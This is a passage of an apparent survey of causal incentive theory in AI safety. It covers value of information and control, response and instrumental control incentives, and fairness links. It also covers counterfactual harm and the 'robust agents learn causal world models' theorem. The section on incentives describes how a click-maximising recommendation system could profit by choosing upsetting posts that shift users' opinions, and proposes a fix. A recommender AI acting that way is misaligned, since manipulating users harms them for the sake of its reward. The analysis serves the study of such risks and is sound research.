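If $O = X \oplus Q$ and the agent must name $Q$ at $D'$, she can work out $Q$ at $D$ and use that decision to pass on the answer, so she doesn't need to see $X$ at $D'$. Carey and colleagues avoided this by making the answer too long for $D$ to transmit. Let $Q$ be two random bits, let $X$ determine which of them $O$ reveals, and limit $D$ to a single bit. At $D'$ the agent must name one of the two bits and state its value. If she sees $X$ there, she knows which bit $O$ revealed and can use $D$ for its value, so she always succeeds. If she doesn't see $X$, the single bit from $D$ cannot convey both which bit was revealed and its value, so she succeeds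 at most three times in four.

On longer info paths, the hidden strings must grow at each fork. A string of $k$ bits picks out one position in a string of $2^k$ bits, which picks out one in a string of $2^{2^k}$ bits, and so on. These models would be absurd as descriptions of real decisions, but a completeness proof needs only one model per graph, however artificial.

### The superimposition problem

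No one has yet managed to do the same for conditions II and III. Any acyclic graph can satisfy condition III by itself, and condition II alone is not very restrictive either, but together they exclude a lot. Carey and colleagues showed that suitable info and control paths exist when the conditions fail, but they could not in general turn those paths into a model where the observation matters.

The obstacle to proving completeness is that the agent can get the same information in other ways. In one graph from Carey and colleagues, the agent making the target decision observes $Z$ and two variables that depend on it, so she might recover $Z$ from those two alone. They conceal $Z$ by restricting one of the variables to a single bit that does not reveal it and adding a little noise to the other. The agent can then attain a utility of 10.99 if she observes $Z$ but at most 10.95 if she does not,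 and even this small difference makes $Z$ material.

Then they add two more decisions, $D_2$ and $D_3$, between the noisy variable and the outcome. The model intends these merely to relay the noisy value. But the agent sees $Z$ at both of them, and she can choose her actions so that

$$D_2 \oplus D_3 = Z.$$

At the target decision she sees both actions and takes their exclusive or to recover $Z$. She still earns the full reward from the two relays, so she reaches the new maximum of 11 with or without the observation. Carey and colleagues call this superimposing the information on other decisions. Adding noise to chance variables doesn't prevent it, because the information leaks through the agent's own choices.

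This shows only that one particular model fails on one graph. A different model might succeed, so Lee and Bareinboim's criterion may still be complete. If every model failed, the graph would be a counterexample, because it would contain an observation that is always worthless but that the criterion cannot rule out. Carey and colleagues left both possibilities open in 2024 and thought that settling the question would take a new idea.

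## Response and control incentives, and their reception in causal inference

Value of information measures what an agent gains from knowing a fact. Safety researchers also want to know which facts will influence an agent's decision and which parts of the world it will try to change. Everitt and colleagues addressed both questions in the 2021 paper that contains their value-of-information theorem, again for diagrams with one decision. They took the concept of value of control from decision analysis and introduced two new concepts, instrumental control incentives and response incentives. They gave a graphical criterion for each of the three and proved it sound and complete.

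### Value of control

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* takes its definition of value of control from Ross Shachter and David Heckerman, who define it as the most that a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable for her. For example, suppose a gardener sees the weather before deciding whether to run the sprinkler, and averages a utility of 8 a day. If a wizard made it rain every day, she would have green grass without running the sprinkler and would get 10, so she should pay up to 2 a day.

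Formally, the wizard replaces the equation for $X$ with a new function $g_X$ of the same parents and noise. $X$ has positive value of control if this can raise the best attainable utility:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g_X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g_X}].$$

Shachter noted in 1986 that $X$ must be an ancestor of a utility node, since otherwise controlling it changes nothing the agent cares about. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the university example, gender is an ancestor of accuracy because the predictor receives it as an input. But gender carries no further information about grades once the high school is known, so an optimal predictor can ignore it, and controlling it has no value. Everitt and colleagues therefore use the minimal reduction, the graph that remains after deleting the arrows from nonrequisite observations. A graph allows $X$ to have positive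 value of control if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

The soundness proof follows the same reasoning as the gender example. Whatever function the wizard installs, some optimal policy ignores the nonrequisite observations. If $X$ could affect utility only through those observations, it has no effect on utility under that policy, and the agent could have done equally well without the wizard. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which controlling $X$ either raises utility directly or gives the agent more useful information.

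### Instrumental control incentives

Value of control predicts behaviour poorly, because an agent may be unable to control the variable. The gardener would like more rain, but she cannot cause it with the sprinkler. An instrumental control incentive requires that control be both useful and possible.

The definition uses a nested counterfactual. On a dry day the gardener's best choice is to run the sprinkler, which gives her $10 - 4 = 6$. If she ran it and paid for the water, but the grass turned out as it would have with the sprinkler off, she would get $-4$. The two values differ, so part of what she gains from her decision comes through the grass. On a wet day the grass is green either way, so the two values are equal and she has no such incentive.

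In general, let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take under decision $d$, and let $\mathrm{pa}^D$ be what the agent has observed. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

for some alternative decision $d$. Researchers in causal inference would recognise the difference between the two sides as a natural indirect effect, which is the part of one variable's effect on another that passes through a third. The definition leaves out side effects. If a recommendation system happens to make its users gloomy and their gloom has no influence on its reward, it has no instrumental control incentive on their mood.

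The criterion is a directed path $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$ from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Soundness is nearly immediate, because if the decision cannot reach $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$, and if $X$ cannot reach a utility node, then changing $X$ does not affect utility.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in terms of why an agent chose its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain from control. The two notions have the same graphical criteria, which are too simple to distinguish them.

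The arrows must also be fully causal. Everitt and colleagues show this with a decision $D$, a variable $X$ that copies it, and a utility $U = X + D$. Writing $U = 2D$ instead removes the arrow from $X$ to $U$ but leaves the distribution of outcomes under every policy unchanged. Both diagrams are acceptable under Heckerman and Shachter's earlier, weaker notion of causality, but only the diagram with the arrow has an instrumental control incentive on $X$. An analyst who only wants the best decision can use either diagram, and so may never have needed the stronger notion that incentive analysis depends on.

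### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to $X$ if, for some setting of the random noise, an intervention on $X$ would change the decision. $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The criterion for this is a directed path from $X$ to the decision in the minimal reduction, which means that $X$ must affect something the agent has reason to look at. Whether a response incentive is good depends on the variable. Designers want a machine to respond to its off switch, but they may not want a hiring system to respond to an applicant's race.

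All the criteria can be run on a fuller version of the recommendation example, in which the system consults a model of the user's opinions before choosing posts:

Original opinions → Model of opinions → Posts → Influenced opinions → Clicks
Original opinions → Influenced opinions, Posts → Clicks

The system's reward is the number of clicks. The only arrow into the decision, from the model of opinions, is requisite, so the minimal reduction is the whole graph. In the table, "yes" means that the property holds in at least one model with this graph.

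| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions | undefined | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks | undefined | no | yes | yes |

Value of information is undefined for the last two because the system cannot observe the results of a decision before making it. The instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions is the worrying entry. If emotional users are easier to predict, for example, the system could earn more clicks by choosing posts that upset people.

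Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, which a separately trained model computes from the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. Influenced opinions then have no path to the reward, so every incentive on them disappears. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it selects posts it expects the user to like. Original opinions also lose their value of information, because the reward now depends on them only through a model the system can already observe.

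The fix works only if the predictor estimates what the *original* user would click. If its training data come from users whose opinions earlier posts have shifted, its predictions can reintroduce the manipulation. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate the clicks each post would receive if the user saw that post alone.

### The link to counterfactual fairness

Response incentives connect this work to an existing literature on fairness. In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues had called a decision counterfactually fair if changing a person's sensitive attribute, and letting the consequences of that change follow, would not alter the decision. For a policy $\pi$ and an attribute $A$, the condition is

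$$P_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a) = P_\pi(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every pair of attribute values $a$ and $a'$, and every set of observations that can occur. Kusner and colleagues also had a graphical condition: a decision can violate counterfactual fairness only if the attribute is one of its ancestors.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a response incentive on $A$ exists exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair towards people who differ in $A$. The criterion therefore shows whether training will favour unfair policies, rather than only whether such policies are possible. In the university example, race and gender are both ancestors of the predicted grade, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either. In the minimal reduction, only race still has a path to the prediction, through the high school. Optimising for accuracy therefore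 creates an incentive to be unfair with respect to race but not gender, and the university can remove that incentive by withholding the high school from the predictor.

Value of information gives the opposite answers here. When the predictor is given an applicant's high school, race has no value of information, because it adds nothing to what the high school indicates about grades. Once the university withholds the high school, the predictor no longer responds to race, but knowing an applicant's race would improve its predictions. The university would then have to watch for other inputs that correlate with race.

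### Unfairness that training introduces

In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) ask when a predictor's outputs are more unequal than the data it was trained on. They compare the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between the groups' average true outcomes, and call the excess *introduced total variation*.

In one example, a system predicts whether job applicants will pass a test from their degree alone. Of the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and for the women the figures are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men's pass rate is only 1.2 percentage points higher than women's. If the system must predict "pass" or "fail" and its training counts errors, it does best by predicting that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap between men's and women's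 predicted pass rates is then 60 points. If the system can instead predict a probability and its training penalises squared error, it predicts 51% for mathematicians and 49% for statisticians, and the gap stays at 1.2 points.

Ashurst and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary loss functions, a graph allows an incentive for introduced variation if and only if some requisite input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. For losses such as squared error, under which the best prediction is the expected outcome, they found that the attribute must also not be an input and must be d-connected to the loss given the inputs. These two additional conditions together amount to the value-of-information criterion.

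Suppose, for example, that equal numbers of men and women have high musical aptitude and that gender does not affect the final exam, but a biased initial test passes every high-aptitude man and only 90% of high-aptitude women. Gender and aptitude both affect the initial score, which makes it a collider, so a predictor that uses only the score would be more accurate if it also used gender to correct for the bias. Without gender, it predicts a final pass rate 4 percentage points lower for women than for men, although the true rates are equal. Adding gender removes this gap. The predicted probability of passing the final exam then rises from 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the initial test, but falls from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed it, which some of them might reasonably resent.

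Everitt and colleagues had left effects along particular causal paths to future work, and Ashurst and colleagues supplied a criterion for them. Suppose human reviewers value maths and statistics degrees at 5 points each, but add a point for men and deduct one for women. If 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, a model that sees only the degree does best by giving mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. An auditor who regarded degrees as a fair basis for hiring might approve this model, even though it uses the degree as a proxy for gender.

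They also checked how often such incentives arise. Using PyCID, the working group's software library, they generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met each criterion. Introduced variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models under the loss that counts errors, and in 16% under losses of the squared-error type. A completeness theorem guarantees only that at least one such model exists, so these figures add useful information, though real hiring data may not resemble random models.

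The paper is a real contribution to the study of fairness, and its co-author Silvia Chiappa had already published methods for path-specific fairness. But Carey and Everitt are also authors, so it is a collaboration rather than outside use.

### An outside proof that uses the theorem

The clearest use outside AI safety is in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023), by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, who worked in mathematics departments in Copenhagen and Zurich. They propose checking whether the utility function gives the decision maker a reason to infer a protected attribute, whereas most definitions of fairness restrict the policy.

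They first choose some *essential features*, which would be a legitimate basis for the decision even if they correlated strongly with the attribute. A utility function is fair, in their sense, if somebody who knew the essential features would gain nothing by also learning the attribute. In their leading example, an employer hires on the basis of application material and wants to maximise $D \cdot Q \cdot W$, where $D$ is 1 if the employer hires the applicant and 0 otherwise, $Q$ is the quality of the applicant's future work, and $W$ is working hours. The protected attribute $S$ is whether the applicant will take parental leave, which reduces $W$. If $Q$ is the essential feature, this utility function is unfair, because an employer who knew $Q$ could still do better by learning $S$. The employer can repair it by counting hours relative to what one would expect given the leave:

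$$D \cdot Q \cdot (W - \mathbb{E}[W \mid S]).$$

Counterfactual fairness does not detect the problem, because future leave has no causal effect on today's application. Even a policy that guesses from age and gender who will take parental leave is counterfactually fair with respect to leave. For the same reason, the graph allows no response incentive on leave, although the employer would profit from guessing who will take it. Jørgensen and colleagues also argue that counterfactual fairness can forbid too much. In a college admissions example where grades are biased and the random part of a grade differs between two groups, the only counterfactually fair policies ignore grades. Their approach lets the college use group membership to correct the grades.

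So they based their theory on Howard's older concept of value of information, not on either of the new incentives. They derived a graphical test for it from the single-decision theorem of Everitt and colleagues. Their version replaces the decision's actual inputs with any chosen set $M$, and $S$ can then have value of information relative to $M$ in the graph if and only if $S$ and $U$ are d-connected given $M$. They prove this by citing the theorem and then showing, in about half a page, that dropping the arrow from $S$ to the decision, and the decision itself from the known variables, doesn't change the answer.

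Outside users used this in a proof, which is the third step on the scale of adoption. They also adopted the term "causal influence diagram". Their paper cites the multi-decision theorem of van Merwijk and colleagues as well, but only among earlier work on influence diagrams.

The practical test for a fair utility function needs only the soundness half of the theorem, which decision analysts had proved by about 2000. The newer completeness half shows that no better graphical test exists. The experiments use no causal graph. In one of them, Jørgensen and colleagues predict reoffending from data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. They treat the severity of the charge as the essential feature and penalise high predictions for African-American defendants just enough to remove the value of knowing race, setting the size of the penalty from data alone. The average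 predicted risk for these defendants falls from 0.56 to 0.44, compared with 0.43 for white defendants, while the prediction error rises from 0.205 to 0.215.

The two groups of researchers have also grown closer. Jørgensen and colleagues thank Jonathan Richens, a co-author of Everitt's, for comments, and Jørgensen and Weichwald later wrote the 2026 paper on collective agency with Lewis Hammond. Their September 2026 version includes a conflict-of-interest statement about the *Journal of Causal Inference*, which suggests that they submitted it there.

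### Citations and silences

Outside the 2022 survey *Causal Machine Learning*, evidence of adoption is weaker. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) is typical in citing Everitt and colleagues as background, listing them with Howard, Matheson and Shachter as part of the influence-diagram tradition. Vassend proposes that causal knowledge should constrain what people value. If a doctor knows whether an antibiotic relieved a patient's symptoms and whether it caused an adverse reaction, the value she places on having given it should not also depend on the patient's risk factors for that reaction. Vassend develops this idea into a counterpart of d-separation for utilities, proves it sound and complete, and gives an algorithm for building influence diagrams. His proofs rely on translating standard results about probability, and none uses an incentive theorem.

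The Columbia group has less reason to cite the safety researchers because it found its own proof of the single-decision theorem. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) devote part of *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* to choosing which variables an agent should observe, the problem that value of information addresses. In their introduction they credit Shachter, Lauritzen and Nilsson, and Koller and Milch for work on planning with influence diagrams, but mention nothing by Everitt, Carey or van Merwijk. One can't infer much from this omission, since they can cite Lee and Bareinboim for the theorem itself and may have drafted much of the introduction years before its release. The newest works in its list of research on causal reinforcement learning date from 2022.

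Ignorance cannot be the explanation either, at least in Lee's case, since he worked with Carey and Evans on insoluble diagrams. The authorship statement in Carey's thesis credits Carey with the proof strategies and describes Lee and Evans as "active supervisors" who commented throughout. The thesis was for a doctorate in statistics, so a statistics department accepted such questions as part of its subject.

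### Carey's own assessment

In the closing chapter of his thesis, Carey concludes that by 2024 the work had given safety researchers a more precise language, and he counts the paper by Jørgensen and colleagues among those that started from the framework. He claims only partial success in practical use. A handful of researchers had tried to turn the incentive concepts into working specifications. For example, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues reduced how much a toy recommendation system changed its users' preferences, and Francis Ward and colleagues applied a behavioural version of instrumental control incentives to language models.

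Carey thinks there are so few partly because the criteria require causal knowledge that designers often lack. To stop a recommendation system from profiting by changing users' preferences, designers must know either how the system represents that influence or how the preferences would have developed without it. Most leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models, and data on users are expensive. Richens and Everitt had proved that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model of its environment, but Carey points out that this knowledge may be spread over millions of numerical weights, where designers cannot easily read it.

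He also concedes that graphical criteria can show whether an incentive is present but not how strong it is. A system that gains almost nothing from manipulating people can have the same diagram as one that gains a great deal. Everitt and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation in 2021, and it is a serious one for an engineer who must choose between two imperfect designs.

The strength of response and instrumental control incentives is difficult to measure because their definitions compare what happens in one world with what happens in another. For the recommendation system, one would need to know how often a user would click on the posts she actually saw if she held the opinions that different posts would have given her. No experiment can show the same user both sets of posts at the same moment, so even unlimited data may not determine the answer. The graphical criteria avoid this difficulty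 because they use no data. Carey concludes that measuring the strength requires either assuming that certain variables are independent or finding definitions that are easier to test.

He advises safety researchers to start from a problem, such as keeping a machine under human control, and to use incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. He calls the search for a complete value-of-information criterion in insoluble diagrams "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety. If that is right, people who solve influence diagrams for a living may have more to gain from such a criterion than the safety researchers trying to prove it.

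## Theorems on harm and on what robust agents must learn

The incentive criteria identify which variables an agent has reason to influence, but not whether its decisions leave people worse off or how much it must know about the world to decide well. Jonathan Richens of DeepMind worked on both questions, with different co-authors. One paper defines harm in terms of structural causal models and proves that most ordinary objectives can lead to needless harm when conditions change. The other proves that an agent that copes with enough changes in conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment.

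### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Suppose half the patients with some disease recover without treatment. Treatment A rescues 60% of the others and hurts nobody. Treatment B cures everyone except a random 20%, whom it kills. On average, 100 patients then divide up as follows:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover untreated, and recover | 50 | 40 |
| Would die untreated, but recover | 30 | 40 |
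| Would die untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would recover untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example in which eighty patients recover under either of two treatments, so an algorithm that counts recoveries rates the two equally. Treatment B, however, kills ten people who would have lived without treatment, and the paper remarks that doctors systematically favour treatment A.

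Their definition follows what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms somebody if she would have been better off without it. One first picks a default action $\bar a$, such as a placebo or standard clinical practice. If the agent takes action $a$ in context $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, Y_{\bar a}) - U(a,x,y)\} \,\big|\, a,x,y\big],$$

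where $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the same person would have had under the default. Exchanging the two utilities gives the benefit, $b$. If recovery is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, treatment A has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, and treatment B has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. The difference is 0.3 both times, which illustrates the paper's first theorem:

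$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a,x] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x].$$

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues make the agent averse to harm by having it maximise $U - \lambda h$ instead. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment A scores 0.8 and treatment B scores 0.7.

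Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade. It either enlarges her stake or, if it is risk-averse enough, cancels the investment, because the penalty treats the market's fluctuations as though the assistant had caused them. The harm-averse assistant makes the $10 trade if $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that, it too multiplies the stake by 20.

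### Why objectives without counterfactuals can fail

Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if its score $J(a,x,y)$ depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. Standard reward functions and scores learned from human feedback are factual. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their main theorem is that for any factual objective, there is a change in how outcomes come about after which some policy that maximises the objective is strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains fully under the new conditions. The theorem assumes that the user cares enough about outcomes that, for a default action and two others, the best outcome of any one is better for her than the worst outcome of any other.

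The two treatments show why this happens. A designer who knows that treatment B kills people could add a penalty for deaths under B, and the agent would then choose A. Now suppose the agent moves to a population where the treatments swap roles and A kills a random 20%. Both treatments still cure 80%, so the expected scores are unchanged and the agent still chooses A. Penalising deaths under A instead would have led the agent to choose B, the lethal treatment, in the original population. With no penalty, the agent is indifferent and could choose the lethal treatment in either population. A factual objective depends on how often each outcome follows each action, and the same frequencies are compatible with different amounts of harm.

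The theorem is stated for every factual objective, but an objective that always rewards the default action is an exception. It can never be strictly harmful, because the default causes no harm by definition, though it also wouldn't help a patient who needs treatment.

Maximising $U - \lambda h$ with any positive $\lambda$ is not strictly harmful in any environment. However, the comparison slightly favours this objective over factual ones, because computing $h$ requires the correct structural causal model of the new conditions, which data alone cannot supply. An agent can retrain on a factual objective using only data from those conditions.

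### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues applied the definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used other researchers' statistical model, fitted to data from randomised trials, to predict how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. They took the improvement as the utility and a dose of zero as the default.

The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg enough to give up 0.2% of the average effect halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced the harm by 90%.

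They also used the model to illustrate the theorem. An objective that penalises variance happens to lead to safer doses here, because outcomes vary more at higher doses. They then added a source of variation that is largest in untreated patients and shrinks as the dose rises. With this change, the same objective leads to a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest average effect.

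The harm figures depend on the assumption that each patient's random terms stay the same whatever dose she takes. The model uses this assumption to calculate what would have happened to a treated patient on a dose of zero. No trial could test the assumption, and these trials only compared different groups of patients.

### A rival causal definition

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern soon proposed a different definition of harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). They say in a footnote that a talk by Richens prompted them to look carefully at harm. Halpern had co-developed the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another.

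On their account, an action harms someone if two conditions hold. The outcome must be worse for her than a *default utility*, which represents what she could reasonably expect, and taking that action rather than some alternative must have caused this outcome rather than a better one. "Caused" has its technical meaning here, which lets one hold other facts fixed when asking what would have happened otherwise.

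Beckers and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so a simple comparison of outcomes implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Because Batman was already dead, the cannonball did not kill him, and Beckers and colleagues hold that fact fixed. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

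The default utility handles a different problem, that of distinguishing harm from a failure to benefit someone. If Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so the default is not having them. A waiter in the United States has reason to expect a tip, so a customer who withholds one harms him.

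Beckers and colleagues make two main criticisms of Richens and colleagues. The first is that somebody who takes the default action can never cause harm under the earlier definition. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the definition implies that the doctor did not harm her. The second concerns cases like Batman's. Richens and colleagues have a more general definition that handles them by counting only effects along selected causal paths, but they don't explain how to select the paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to get whatever answer she likes. (Their own definition also leaves the modeller a lot of freedom, in choosing the default utility, which they regard as an advantage.)

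*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, reanalyses the two treatments. It also finds treatment A less harmful, but puts the share of patients harmed at 16% for A and 20% for B, compared with 0% and 10% on the earlier definition. These figures can be recovered from the table above. Of every 100 patients, 20 die under treatment A, and treatment B would have cured 16 of them (80%). Treatment B kills 20, all of whom count as harmed if one includes those the disease would have killed anyway, as in the Batman example. The 16% figure seems odd, because it implies that a doctor who gives a treatment that never hurts anybody still harms the patients whom a more dangerous treatment might have saved.

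Richens and colleagues replied in the published version of their paper that the rival definition finds harm in harmless actions. They also pointed out that it is computationally intractable except in simple models, so nobody could apply it to their dose-response example, which has continuous doses and outcomes. Beckers and colleagues concede the intractability but expect realistic questions about harm to involve few variables. An expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* repeats the criticisms.

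Causation experts who had no part in the original paper therefore took it seriously enough to write two papers in response, although they rejected its definition. They share some of its motivation, since they want a definition that courts and regulators could apply to autonomous systems.

### The statisticians' objections

In a related debate in medical statistics, Judea Pearl and his collaborators had proposed choosing treatments for individual patients partly by what would have happened to them under the treatment they did not receive. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, called this approach "dangerously misguided" and argued for ordinary statistical decision theory, in which only the outcomes that actually occur matter. They were responding to Pearl's group, not to Richens and colleagues, but most of their objections apply to both.

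The most basic objection is that trial data alone cannot show how much harm a treatment does, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of either treatment A or treatment B would show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated ones recover. These figures fit a treatment that kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, but they also fit one that kills up to 20 such people in every 100 patients. To tell the two treatments apart, a doctor needs further knowledge, such as what the patients died of. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume in their theorems that the causal model is known, and describe how to find an upper bound on the harm when it is not.

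Aversion to harm can lead to more deaths, even when the agent has perfect knowledge. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud argue in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the policy that is best by the counterfactual standard than under the one that is best by the ordinary standard. Suppose treatment B were improved so that it killed a random 19% of patients instead of 20%. It would then save one more patient in 100 than treatment A, but an agent with $\lambda = 1$ would still choose A, because B would kill 9.5 patients in 100 who would have recovered untreated. Some people would endorse that choice because they believe killing is worse than letting die, but a health minister might not.

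Scott Mueller and Pearl objected in a commentary that a rational decision maker should not ignore counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), where they claim to show that the two approaches always agree about harm in uncontroversial cases.

Stensrud returned to the subject in *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025). They name Richens and colleagues among those who use a counterfactual notion of harm, and they imagine three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis. The numbers rank the outcomes from worst (1) to best (6).

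- With no treatment, one patient in six dies (1) and the others still have latent tuberculosis (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop an extensively drug-resistant form (2) and half are cured with side effects (5).
- With weak antibiotics, five in six develop a less resistant form (3) and one in six is cured without side effects (6).

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. All three options have an average rank of 3.5, so a doctor who used the ranks as utilities would be indifferent between them.

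This is a good argument against counting the people harmed, but a weaker one against the definition in *Counterfactual harm*, which also measures how much worse off each person is. An agent that maximises $U - \lambda h$ and treats its current option as the default will switch only if the new option has higher expected utility, or the same expected utility and no harm. Every harmful switch therefore raises expected utility, so a series of them can't lead back to where it started.

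Other researchers have applied the concept of counterfactual harm where the comparison is easier to justify. Some decision-support systems narrow a choice down to a few options and require the person to pick one. This makes people more accurate on average, but someone who would have given the right answer alone may now give a wrong one. The default for comparison is therefore the person's own unaided judgement. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) gives an algorithm for keeping the frequency of such cases below a limit that the user chooses. In data from two experiments with human subjects, less harm meant lower accuracy. The method does not need the theorem about changed conditions. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025), whose title describes the kind of objective that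 Dawid and Senn reject, also cites Richens and colleagues.

### What a robust agent must know

An agent needs a causal model to avoid counterfactual harm, and some critics doubted that anyone could supply one for a realistic system. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue that sufficiently capable agents must have learned one already. A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition. An agent must know how the direct causes of its utility work to keep its utility high under many kinds of disturbance. It must also know what causes those direct causes to cope with disturbances to them, and so on back through the whole causal graph.

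The model in question is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a causal graph and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It predicts the results of interventions. The theorem considers an agent that makes one decision in a causal influence diagram and assumes the following:

- **Unmediated decision.** The decision affects utility directly, and does not affect any other variable that affects utility. A weather forecaster is in this position, but a driver is not.
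- **Domain dependence.** No single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over the environment.
- **Robustness.** The agent does well after every *local intervention*, which changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for example by setting it to a constant or flipping it. The agent must also do well when chance decides which of several such interventions takes place, and when some of its observations are missing.

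The agent is told which intervention has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that wasn't told would need at least the same knowledge. "Doing well" means that the agent's regret, the gap between the highest possible expected utility and its own, is at most $\delta$.

If $\delta = 0$, one can work out the entire causal graph and all the probabilities, for every variable that affects utility, from the agent's policies alone. If $\delta$ is small, one can recover an approximate model $P'$ with

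$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

where the error $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero at $\delta = 0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$ at first. The recovered graph may lack some weak causal links but contains no false ones. A converse also holds, since anybody with an approximately correct model can use it to find policies with low regret. The theorem allows exceptions for finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes only the variance of utility and never its average.

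### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose an agent must say each morning whether a lawn is wet or dry, without seeing it, and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. The lawn is wet 80% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 30% of the time when it is off. An observer knows how the agent is rewarded and can see its answers, but doesn't know these percentages and can't see the sprinkler or the lawn.

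1. The observer asks what the agent would say if somebody turned the sprinkler on. It answers "wet".
2. The observer asks what it would say if somebody dried the lawn completely. It answers "dry".
3. The observer then describes a lottery, in which the first intervention happens with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. The lawn is wet with probability $0.8q$, so the agent changes its answer where $0.8q = 0.5$, at $q = 0.625$.
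4. From the point where the answer changes, the observer calculates $0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8$, the probability of a wet lawn with the sprinkler on.

Repeating this with the sprinkler off, and with a thorough soaking as the alternative, gives a switch at $q \approx 0.714$, so the lawn is dry 70% of the time when the sprinkler is off. The sprinkler must affect the lawn, because the lawn is wet 30% of the time with it off and 80% with it on. The observer can then leave the sprinkler on its usual timer and find the overall probability of a wet lawn in the same way. If that probability is 60%, the sprinkler must be on 60% of the time. In larger graphs, the procedure starts with the direct causes of utility and works backwards, with each step using the results of earlier ones.

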